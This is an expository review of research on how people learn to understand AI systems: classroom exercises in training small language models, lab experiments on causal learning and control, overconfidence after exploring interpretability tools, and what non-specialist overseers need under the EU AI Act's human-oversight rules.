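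The 162 participants were taking a first-year computing course at a Finnish university, and the course had not yet covered machine learning. Before and after the homework, they explained in their own words how and why language models sometimes produce false or nonsensical text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had searched the web badly or had mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The increase in answers about data is much too large to be due to chance.

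It is less certain that training the model caused the change, because every student did the homework and there was no comparison group. Students may have read about language models during the week, discussed the task with one another, or thought harder about the question because they had seen it before. A second group that read two pages about training data and answered the same questions would have shown how much the hands-on work added.

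The software also pointed students towards the answer that became more common. Its first window asks the user to select training data, and an indicator shows whether there is enough for the chosen model. After an evening with it, students would have data on their minds when asked what goes wrong with language models, some because they understood why data matters and others because they remembered the most prominent word on the screen. The researchers acknowledge that the activity did not produce complete or expert mental models, and they say their analysis examined the kinds of explanation students gave rather than what each student learned.

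Some of the students' explanations may be true of the small model but misleading about a large one. Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. This is an excellent explanation of why a model trained for three minutes on Shakespeare writes nonsense, but a poor explanation of why a commercial chatbot invents a court case, since the chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of text and can still make up a plausible case name. The researchers put answers about the model's predictive nature in a separate category, although such an answer would often explain the invented case better than one about data.

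Asking students to make predictions could distinguish between these possibilities. Students who had trained a model on Shakespeare could predict what it would write after further training on children's stories, then train it and check. To test whether the lesson extends to large models, researchers could show the students several errors by a commercial chatbot and ask which ones more training data would probably fix. A student who answers "all of them" has learned that training data matters but not which errors more of it can fix.

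### Robots, fruit and younger learners

Learners can see the whole mechanism of a simpler system. *Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (Sydora, Er and Muehlebach, 2026) describes a two-day course for 12- to 17-year-olds that follows constructionist principles and requires no programming. In one activity, students measure the colour and length of apples and bananas with a LEGO device. Each fruit becomes a point on a graph, and the software gives a new fruit the most common label among the nearest points. Students then measure an orange, which the system must classify as an apple or a banana because those are its only two classes. They also label some fruit wrongly on purpose and see how this distorts the boundary between the classes.

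These experiments are well chosen because each produces a failure that students can trace to its cause on the graph. In another activity, students launch table-tennis balls at different motor speeds and adjust a line by hand to fit the distances before letting the computer find the best line.

The evaluation can't show how much the students learned from this. Of the 23 people who took the course, 14 joined the study and rated their own understanding before and after. The ratings rose significantly, but self-ratings are a poor substitute for scored answers, and the study had no comparison group. Even a student who fully understands how the fruit detector votes will not find a similar graph inside a language model.

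Children's ideas about AI also change without any special activity. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) studied 106 children in grades 3 to 8, using visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. Some children thought that AI follows rules people have given it, some that it finds patterns in data, and some that it is intelligent because it is a computer. The last view was rarer in higher grades and absent by grade 7, when most children described AI as finding patterns. A months-long hands-on course would therefore need a comparison group of the same age, or its designers might credit the course with what children pick up as they grow older.

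Dangol and colleagues also found that children had trouble generalising their knowledge of AI from one context to another, and that some existing lessons encourage misconceptions about the limits of the newest models. Students who train a small model in class could acquire similar misconceptions. They watch a network of 4 million parameters struggle to write a sensible paragraph, while Llama-3.1-70B has about 17,500 times as many parameters. A good test of transfer would therefore include some questions whose correct answers differ between the two models, so that students who only repeat what they saw in class will get them wrong.

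## Laboratory studies of learning by intervening and by controlling

Psychologists can avoid some of the difficulties of classroom research by building small artificial systems whose rules they know exactly. In experiments on causal learning, people work out how a system is connected better when they can change its parts than when they only watch it run. In experiments on control, however, people get better at producing the output they want without getting better at answering questions about the system. These results seem to conflict, but differences in what people were trying to do and which questions they were asked explain much of the conflict.

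### Watching a system run and changing it

Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to imagine that they were engineers testing a rocket. High temperature caused high pressure 80% of the time, high pressure caused a launch 80% of the time, and neither effect had any other cause. The students watched 50 tests that followed this pattern, then chose among five diagrams of what caused what.

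| Temperature | Pressure | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 16 | 4 |
| High | Low | 0 | 5 |
| Low | High | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 25 |

Participants overwhelmingly preferred a diagram in which temperature and pressure each contribute to the launch but don't affect each other. The test data contradict this, because pressure was high in 20 of the 25 hot tests and in none of the 25 cold ones. But someone who only watches can't find out what high pressure does at a low temperature, because that combination never occurs.

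The same students also did a version of the task, with a different cover story, in which they could set one of the two causes before each test. Someone who sets the pressure to high will find the temperature still low about half the time, so pressure doesn't affect temperature. The rocket will launch about 80% of the time whether the temperature is high or low, so pressure doesn't need help from temperature. The correct diagram became the most popular choice, though the students' choices overall were still not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Nineteen of the 33 students recognised that temperature makes no further difference once the pressure is high, compared with eight when they only watched.

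Lagnado and Sloman also asked the students how likely the pressure was to be high when the temperature was low. This never happens in the undisturbed system, and the students had seen it only when they set the pressure themselves. Yet their estimates were close to how often they had seen it. They may have thought the question was about what they had seen. If not, they had confused what the system does with what they had done to it.

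Someone who patches an activation could make the same mistake. Once replaced, the activation no longer depends on the earlier layers, just as pressure no longer depends on temperature when someone sets it directly. The altered run can therefore contain combinations of activations that the network never produces by itself. Steering differs slightly because it adds to an activation that still depends on the earlier layers.

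Other experiments found a clearer benefit. In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) gave people three tasks. Participants could distinguish between causal explanations to some extent by observation alone, but did substantially better when they saw the effects of their own interventions.

The advantage may come partly from timing. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people who intervened on a causal chain again chose the correct explanation more often than people who watched, and two further experiments ruled out better information as the reason. A fourth experiment supported a simpler account: people treat whatever changes after their own action as its effect. This rule works well when nothing else is changing, but it is less reliable with a chatbot, whose text may change even when moving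 a slider had no effect.

### Choosing an intervention and watching someone else's

People who intervene see events that would not otherwise have happened, and they also choose which events to see. To separate the effects of these, psychologists use yoked designs, in which one person acts and another watches the same actions and results. If the person who acts learns more, the difference can't be due to seeing better evidence.

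Suppose one person suspects that a red light switches on a yellow light, which switches on a blue one. This person disconnects the yellow light and turns on the red, and the blue stays dark, as expected. A second person, who wonders whether the blue light switches on the red one, learns nothing about that question from watching the same events.

Choosing might also help by making people more attentive. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared these explanations in an experiment on learning categories. Some people chose which examples to see, and others saw examples that someone else had chosen. The benefit of choosing depended on the kind of rule that separated the categories, which would be surprising if choosing only made people more attentive. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of choosing. They also found that people learned better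 when they received examples before choosing their own than when they chose first, perhaps because people need some idea of a system to choose a good test of it.

Choosing interventions doesn't always help. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children from the age of six or seven could use the results of their interventions to identify a causal chain, and those who chose more informative interventions were more likely to get it right. In a second experiment, children who neither chose nor carried out the interventions performed no worse. More informative interventions no longer predicted better answers, so these children were apparently learning in some other way. Gureckis and Markant had already written in *Self-Directed Learning* (2012) that the limits of the advantage were poorly understood.

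Yoked designs also put the watcher at a disadvantage, because they have to follow another participant's choices, which may not follow any plan. A teacher would show a beginner a better sequence and explain each step. So if people learn more by choosing than by watching the same events, that doesn't show that choosing is better than a good demonstration. A comparison between PatchLens users and people who watch recordings of their patches would have the same limitation unless a third group watched recordings of an expert's patches.

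### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people who were trying to control a system rather than work out its structure. In their best-known task, participants manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they choose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, and the computer tells them how much sugar the factory produced. With *W* for the workforce in hundreds and *P* for the output in thousands of tons, the rule is

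*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

where *t* is the current turn and *t* − 1 the one before. Output never falls below 1 or rises above 12, and on about two-thirds of turns the computer adds or subtracts 1 at random. The target is 9, but 8 and 10 also count.

The minus sign makes the factory awkward to manage. If the last output was 6 and the manager hires 900 workers, the next output is 18 − 6 = 12. If the manager then keeps the same workforce, output falls to 18 − 12 = 6, and without the random changes it would keep alternating between 12 and 6. A manager who knew the equation would set the workforce, in hundreds, to the average of the last output and the target of 9. After an output of 5, that means 700 workers, which gives 14 − 5 = 9. This manager would be on target in about 25 turns out of 30, even with the random changes.

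Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants significantly better at controlling the system but had no effect on their answers to written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved the answers, but it improved control only when participants also had to think aloud while managing the system. Dienes and Berry (1997) describe the wider finding as people learning to keep a system at a chosen level without being able to tell others how to decide what to do.

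People who controlled a system better tended to answer questions about it less accurately. According to *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995), nine of the ten correlations in the original study were negative, and the average was −0.31. Some psychologists concluded that people have two competing ways of learning, one deliberate and reportable, the other unselective and hard to put into words.

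### Why good controllers answered badly

Buchner and colleagues offered a less dramatic explanation. The factory has 144 combinations of last output and new workforce, and a typical question describes one of them and asks what the output will be. Good managers spend most of their turns near the target, so they see fewer combinations than bad managers, who keep missing it.

To test this, 38 students managed the factory for two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who met more combinations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and later answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of questions about combinations they had met and 39% of questions about those they had not. The correlation between being on target and answering correctly was only −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. A statistical analysis separated out ten students, most of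 whom had done well at both tasks or badly at both. Among the other 28, the correlation was −0.73. But removing such students would make almost any correlation more negative, so the larger figure adds little evidence.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, being made to explore more did not improve learning. Some students kept one target for three blocks of 20 turns, and others got a new target in each block. Those with changing targets met more combinations (39.5 on average, against 31.1) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7). Buchner and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that there were too many combinations to memorise, which would matter only for students who did not know the equation.

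The control scores are also hard to interpret, because a manager could match the students' average while ignoring what the factory did. Buchner and colleagues simulated managers who always hired 900 workers because the target was 9,000 tons. These managers were on target in an average of 10.3 of 30 turns, while the students averaged 7.6 in the first block and about 9 in the second.

These criticisms weaken the case for two competing kinds of learning, but they don't overturn Berry and Broadbent's finding that practice improved people's control of the system without improving their answers to questions about it. The criticisms suggest that people may have been practising rules of thumb that the questions didn't cover. A test for DimSteer users could have the same problem if it included questions about slider positions that skilled users have no reason to try. The software could record which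 positions each person tried, so that researchers could distinguish remembered results from real predictions.

### Trying to reach a target and trying to find a rule

Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak (1996) tested whether having a target interferes with learning. Their participants explored a simulated tank in which inputs such as salt and temperature affected the numbers of several sea creatures. Some knew the target numbers from the start, while others explored without a target. When both groups later tried to reach the same target, they did about equally well. But those who had explored without a target knew more about how the tank worked and did better at reaching a new one.

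For example, suppose the number of crabs in a simplified tank is 10 times the salt setting, and temperature has no effect. Both settings start at 0, and the goal is 60 crabs. One person raises both to 6, gets 60 crabs and stops. That result fits at least three rules.

| Salt | Temperature | If only salt matters | If only temperature matters | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
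| 6 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

Another person raises only the salt and also gets 60, which rules out the other two rules. If the first person believes that both settings matter equally, they won't discover the mistake by succeeding again. For a new target of 90 crabs, they will set both to 9, which works. They will discover it only if something forces them to use different values for the two settings. With the temperature stuck at 6, for example, they would expect a salt setting of 12 to produce 90 crabs, but would get 120.

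Vollmeyer and her colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results. People with a target try to get closer to it, whereas people without one are more likely to test ideas about the inputs.

Varying one input at a time can also miss inputs that only have an effect together. If the number of crabs were salt multiplied by temperature, and both started at 0, raising only one would produce no crabs, so both would look irrelevant. The person would also have to raise them together, for the same reason that researchers sometimes have to patch two parts of a network at once.

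Later work found that specific goals can also help. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman had people predict which way a balance scale would tip. Having no specific goal led some of them to discover the rule, but among those who didn't discover it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the difficult problems. *Goal Specificity and Learning* reviews other studies in which specific goals helped people learn, and discusses a theory that a goal's effect depends on whether it suits the lesson.

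If that theory is right, a designer can choose targets that are hard to reach without the relevant knowledge. In the two-number steering example near the start, the designer could ask a user to raise politeness from −1 to 2 while keeping length at 1.5. The user would have to move the two sliders equally far in opposite directions, and is unlikely to reach the target quickly without noticing that each slider affects both properties.

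Asking people to state rules may matter more than letting them act. In *Seeing is as Good as Doing*, Osman (2008) had 96 people learn about a changing system either by acting on it or by observing it. Within each group, some had to describe the changes as "if … then" statements. These people controlled the system better, knew more about it and judged their own knowledge more accurately, whether they had acted or observed. With so few people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for acting. It is still good evidence that people can learn to control a system by watching it if they try to work out its rules.

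### Few variables and fixed rules

The experiments suggest that people learn a system's structure by acting on it when they have more than one explanation in mind, make a change that would distinguish between the explanations, and can be fairly sure that the change caused what followed. Slider users who only want a better draft have little reason to consider several explanations or test them, and random word choice makes it harder to tell whether moving the slider caused a difference in the text.

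Even people who do all three may find a network much harder than a laboratory system. The rocket had three variables, and the sugar factory had one input and one output. Participants knew from the start what the variables were, and Lagnado and Sloman's students had only five diagrams to choose from. Three variables can be connected in 25 ways without forming a loop, but ten can be connected in more than four billion billion ways.

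People who study a language model don't have to search for its connections, because engineers already know them, but they don't know what the numbers represent or how their effects combine. Participants who tested the rocket, by contrast, didn't first have to work out what "temperature" meant.

The rules also stayed the same throughout each laboratory task. A trained network's weights are fixed too, but the controls for it may change, as DimSteer's sliders do from prompt to prompt. The sugar factory would be much harder to learn if the workforce control sometimes changed something else.

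## Whether having controls raises confidence more than accuracy

People overestimate how well they understand AI systems after exploring explanations of them, but there is no good evidence that controls make this worse. Controls add to overconfidence only if they raise confidence more than accuracy. Suppose people who read a fixed explanation expect to get 60% of a test right and get 50%. If people who also have sliders expect 75% and get 65%, both groups are overconfident by 10 points. If the slider group expects 75% but gets only 50%, the sliders have added 15 points of overconfidence. None of the studies below measured confidence and accuracy on the same scale both with and without controls, so the evidence comes from partial comparisons.

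### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then gave themselves lower ratings than before. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

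Someone who opens cans every day may at first rate their understanding of a can opener highly, then find that they can't explain how turning the handle moves the blade around the rim. They have mistaken a good functional mental model for a structural one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Likewise, DimSteer users who rate how well they understand the model's tone may be rating how well they can use the slider.

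A fall in people's ratings of their knowledge doesn't show that they have noticed a particular gap. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so some people may be becoming more cautious in general.

### Exploring a loan algorithm

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to AI and added a scored test. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applicants and an algorithm's estimate of each one's risk of default. Coloured cells showed how much each attribute had moved the estimate from the average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate for one applicant by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load other applicants, or make up an applicant and see how changing an attribute affected the estimate.

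Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. The online group first studied the algorithm's estimates without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations, wrote an account of how the algorithm worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results.

| Average self-rated understanding, out of 7 | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates only | – | 4.33 |
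| After exploring explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People chose among five ranges of risk in six questions and among three applicants in two. Guessing would average 6/5 + 2/3, or about 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both knew something about the algorithm but could rarely predict it.

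Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants had overestimated their understanding. The falling ratings support this, but the size of the overestimate is unclear. A rating of 4 meant that a participant understood which attributes mattered more than others, and someone could understand that and still choose the wrong range of risk. Many online participants lowered their ratings even after getting five of the eight questions right, so the drop may reflect how well they had hoped to do as much as what they knew.

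The experiment can't show whether the controls contributed, because everyone who saw the explanations also had the controls. But the online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after five minutes with a table of estimates. The rating rose by only 0.42 points with the explanations and controls, and some of that may have come from the extra time.

People can also become overconfident when they have nothing to adjust. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites research suggesting that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them, as in an online video. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, arguing that a fluent answer with well-ordered reasons can make a question feel settled, so users stop checking. The argument is plausible, but it relies on earlier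 research, including the loan study, rather than a new experiment with language models.

### Settings that do nothing and forecasts people can adjust

A control that doesn't work might still make people feel better about a system. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018) with a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be. One version shuffled the posts at random, but people who had it still rated their satisfaction about one point higher on a seven-point scale than people with no slider. When posts didn't match the setting, participants easily found reasons to think they did.

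Vaccaro later helped repeat the experiment on a larger scale in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025). The 762 participants browsed a feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points after conversion to a seven-point scale. Only 64 of the 226 people with the fake slider used it, and using it raised the estimated chance of giving a high rating for feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

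Hsu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the original study partly because its feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled them gave people something new to read. If so, the "fake" control was useful, and people were right to be more satisfied with it.

Both studies measured how people felt about the feed, not whether they could predict what the slider would do. The explanations people invented in the first study are more relevant to understanding. A DimSteer user who expects a more formal draft might likewise see formality in changes that have little to do with it.

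*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants made forecasts for money and chose whether to rely on their own judgement or on an algorithm they knew was imperfect. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could make only very limited changes, and they forecast better as a result. But people can adjust a forecast slightly without knowing how the algorithm produced it, so neither their choice nor their better forecasts show that they understood the algorithm.

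Having a choice doesn't generally make people overconfident about what will happen. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing among equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. The experiments tested expectations about outcomes, not understanding, but they make it harder to assume that any control will produce a false sense of mastery.

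### Experts and lay readers

Technical training doesn't protect people from trusting explanations too much. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two interpretability tools to look for common problems in data and models. According to a summary by Chromik and colleagues, even these specialists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems. Some people also took the fact that there was an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate, according to a later paper by Kaur and other colleagues.

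Lay readers can misread even a very simple explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences each, with every word shaded to show its supposed importance to a model. People rated how important a given word was, such as "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don." The shading was random, so knowing what the words meant couldn't help. Yet people rated short words as less important than the shading indicated, and sentence length and the word's emotional tone also affected their ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the surrounding words affected ratings too.

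When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, the effect of word length disappeared, so some of the problem lay in the display, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. The readers got no feedback on their ratings, so they couldn't discover their mistakes. They also didn't rate their confidence, so the experiment shows misreading rather than overconfidence.

### When a prediction fails

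Controls could reduce overconfidence by letting people test what they believe. Six of the participants in the loan study thought aloud as they explored. One decided that applicants' credit history predicted their estimated risk regardless of their other attributes, then loaded more applicants and found an exception. Another noticed an unusually strong colour and realised that the attributes affected one another. When an applicant's result was unexpected, participants often copied that applicant into the editing row and changed one attribute at a time to find out why.

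But a surprise doesn't always lead people to doubt their own understanding. Some participants assumed that an attribute such as the number of dependants would always push the risk in the same direction. When they found cases where it didn't, they called the AI's behaviour "illogical", though these cases were good evidence that their own idea of the algorithm was wrong.

Making predictions seems to lower people's ratings only if they then see whether they were right. Neither group's average fell after the eight prediction questions, but 45% of the moderated group and 67% of the online group lowered their ratings when they saw the correct answers and their scores. Writing an account of the algorithm had a less consistent effect. It lowered the average by 0.65 points in the moderated group but by only 0.14 online, where people spent about seven minutes on it rather than eleven.

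People can see the result of moving a slider within seconds, but someone who hasn't written down a prediction could notice that a draft is more polite, miss that it is also longer, and feel that it turned out as expected.

### Adding controls to the same explanations

The most direct comparison of fixed and interactive explanations is *Interpretability Gone Bad*, by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024). They asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five questions about a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had no ready-made explanations and had to write code or follow links to get any. Two groups had fixed charts from different explanation methods. Two more had interactive tools based on the same methods, which let them, for example, edit a person's details and see the new prediction.

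| Average | No ready-made explanations | Fixed charts | Interactive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% and 42% | 41% and 42% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 and 4.6 | 3.3 and 4.6 |
| Mental effort, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.3 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 4.7 |

Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two as correct, so guessing would score 40%. The groups with charts or interactive tools scored barely higher, but they were more confident in their answers than the group without ready-made explanations. Participants' experience with machine learning did not affect how readily they settled for a plausible answer, though those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer just because a chart made it look right.

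People with interactive tools were about as accurate as people with fixed charts and reported about the same confidence, so the controls did not add to the overconfidence. Kaur and colleagues did not test the differences in confidence for statistical significance, and with 22 to 25 people in each group they could have missed a modest one. The result is also better evidence about having controls available than about using them, because many participants may have barely touched the controls. They spent less than five minutes on all five questions, and some found the tools too burdensome to explore.

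Other comparisons don't show that controls inflate confidence either. Kölmel and colleagues' students rated their understanding lower when they set the sliders themselves, and in the 246-person chart experiment, confidence rose among people who had neither a chart nor controls. The PatchLens self-ratings can't isolate the effect of controls because the comparison group also had something to adjust. The music recommender's users who had no lesson on how it worked did grow more confident, which is the closest thing to evidence against controls. But that study had no group that listened without making corrections, so familiarity alone might explain the increase.

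These results are evidence that explanations, and sometimes familiarity alone, cause overconfidence. They don't show that controls do, but they don't rule it out for every kind of control. The interactive tools and Kölmel and colleagues' sliders took a lot of effort to use, and people who struggle with a tool have a reason to doubt that they understand what it shows them. DimSteer's sliders take little effort and usually produce roughly the text the user wanted. If any controls give people a false sense of understanding, they are probably easy ones like these, which none of the comparisons tested.

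## What non-specialist overseers need from interpretability tools

Non-specialist overseers supervise an AI system as part of another job. For example, a caseworker receives a recommendation to refuse someone sickness benefit, a nurse sees a ranking of patients in an emergency department, an inspector gets a list of restaurants to visit, and a manager is responsible for a chatbot that talks to customers. They have to notice wrong outputs, judge when to rely on the system, and stop it or call in someone else when something is wrong. An interpretability tool is useful to them only if it makes them better at these tasks. Recent experiments suggest that teaching people how an AI system works doesn't reliably improve their checking, though letting them practise on its actual errors looks more promising.

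### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act makes these tasks legal requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk (European Commission text, as amended up to July 2026). Suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's relevant capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret output correctly, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

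According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also suspend a system and inform the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. However well a caseworker understands the model, they can't do the job if they spot a pattern of wrong refusals but have no power to pause the system and nobody to tell.

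None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains which benefits software will count as high-risk. A system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit will count even if a caseworker makes the decision. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits will also count. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt as long as the caseworker reviews the information. A caseworker could therefore be the legally required overseer of one chatbot but not of another that looks the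 same.

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an aid to reading a system's output, but it does not require overseers to see or change the model's internals. It also does not define how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective and when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. An office could set its own standard by testing overseers on cases where it already knows the right answer.

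Some people who fail such a test would probably feel sure of their answers. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants' final answers agreed with it in nine. Their confidence in those nine averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a correct answer.

### Whether knowing the mechanism improves checking

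Rismani and colleagues gave 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants 20 minutes to write a cover letter with one. The assistant offered five suggestions at a time, and the researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of the five. Half the participants had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The rest had watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions and how the software filters them.

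People who watched the longer video answered more questions about the mechanism correctly, but their letters contained more language errors (*d* = 0.67). They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because earlier research suggested that people who understand a system better can guide it more effectively. Their pilot with eight people had also supported that prediction, with errors in 11% of the suggestions people accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one.

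Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much. Language may also have played a part, since 16 of the 24 people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the longer one. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained the errors people accepted, but a sample of 48 is too small to rule it out.

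The longer video also contained nothing that would help anyone spot a wrong verb ending. Hearing that the software filters suggestions might even have led people to assume it had removed the bad ones, when it only removed duplicates and blocked content. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people can understand a mechanism better without checking its output better, but much weaker evidence that understanding does harm.

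In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 19 Estonian high-school students spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT predicts the next token, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely. Another 17 read only the general introduction to the same text. Both groups then tried eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for half the puzzles.

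| Share of ChatGPT's answers that students accepted | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 49% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 63% | 81% |

The full text made students significantly more likely to reject correct answers. Its effect on wrong answers is unclear, because the 95% interval runs from about 27 points fewer accepted to 13 points more. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, since that should have made them reject more wrong answers too. But the students did reject slightly more wrong answers, and the study is too small to show whether that difference was real.

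The puzzles may explain why the lesson didn't help. Students in the two groups rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose from four other options, one of which was correct. They picked the correct one 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who can't solve a puzzle will have trouble telling whether ChatGPT has solved it. They can learn from a text about token prediction that some answers will be wrong, but it won't help them identify which ones.

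Short lessons can work. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, though with a different AI system.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they fail, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, ran it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop, and 40 who had not, used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

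Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, against 66.7% for the others. Both groups accepted the complete prompts about equally often. When pupils who had attended accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for the others. They also judged the correctness of the chatbot's answers better, and their own final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3.

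The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Clerc and colleagues also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Some of the improvement may come from pupils doing as they were told, since the workshop had encouraged them to continue the conversation when an answer fell short. This explains the difference in final scores less easily, but that difference is small.

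These results conflict less than they seem to, because participants in each study had to find different errors. Rismani and colleagues' participants learned how software produces suggestions and then had to notice bad grammar. Puppart and Aru's students learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and then had to find one in an argument they could barely follow, without being able to question it. Clerc and colleagues' pupils practised comparing a prompt with a task, and could do the same in the test because the missing information was on the sheet in front of them. These pupils also trained for much longer, which may account for some of the difference.

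A caseworker who compares a recommendation with an applicant's payslips is in the same position as those pupils. But someone who sees a dial reading "caution: 0.4" has nothing to compare it with unless the tool connects the number to cases they know how to judge.

### Learning where a system fails

People can also learn about a system's weaknesses from its outputs alone. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French with a machine's English translation of each sentence. Participants decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate program then read the finished passage and answered a question about it.

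The scoring discouraged people from sending every sentence. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with a deduction for each sentence sent, and people lost six points if they missed an error that produced a wrong answer. In a four-sentence passage, someone who sent only the sentence that mattered earned nine points. Sending two sentences earned six points, and sending all four earned none.

Participants' scores generally rose as they worked through the passages. People who spoke fluent or intermediate French improved, while those with basic French increasingly sent sentences unnecessarily. Participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural translations and from unclear speech. They had the most trouble with errors related to a passage's topic, although the sport passages contained most of the errors and the science passages were mostly correct.

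A caseworker will probably notice a garbled sentence without help, but may read hundreds of recommendations without noticing that the system does worse with self-employed applicants. A tool can show this pattern by grouping errors by type of case.

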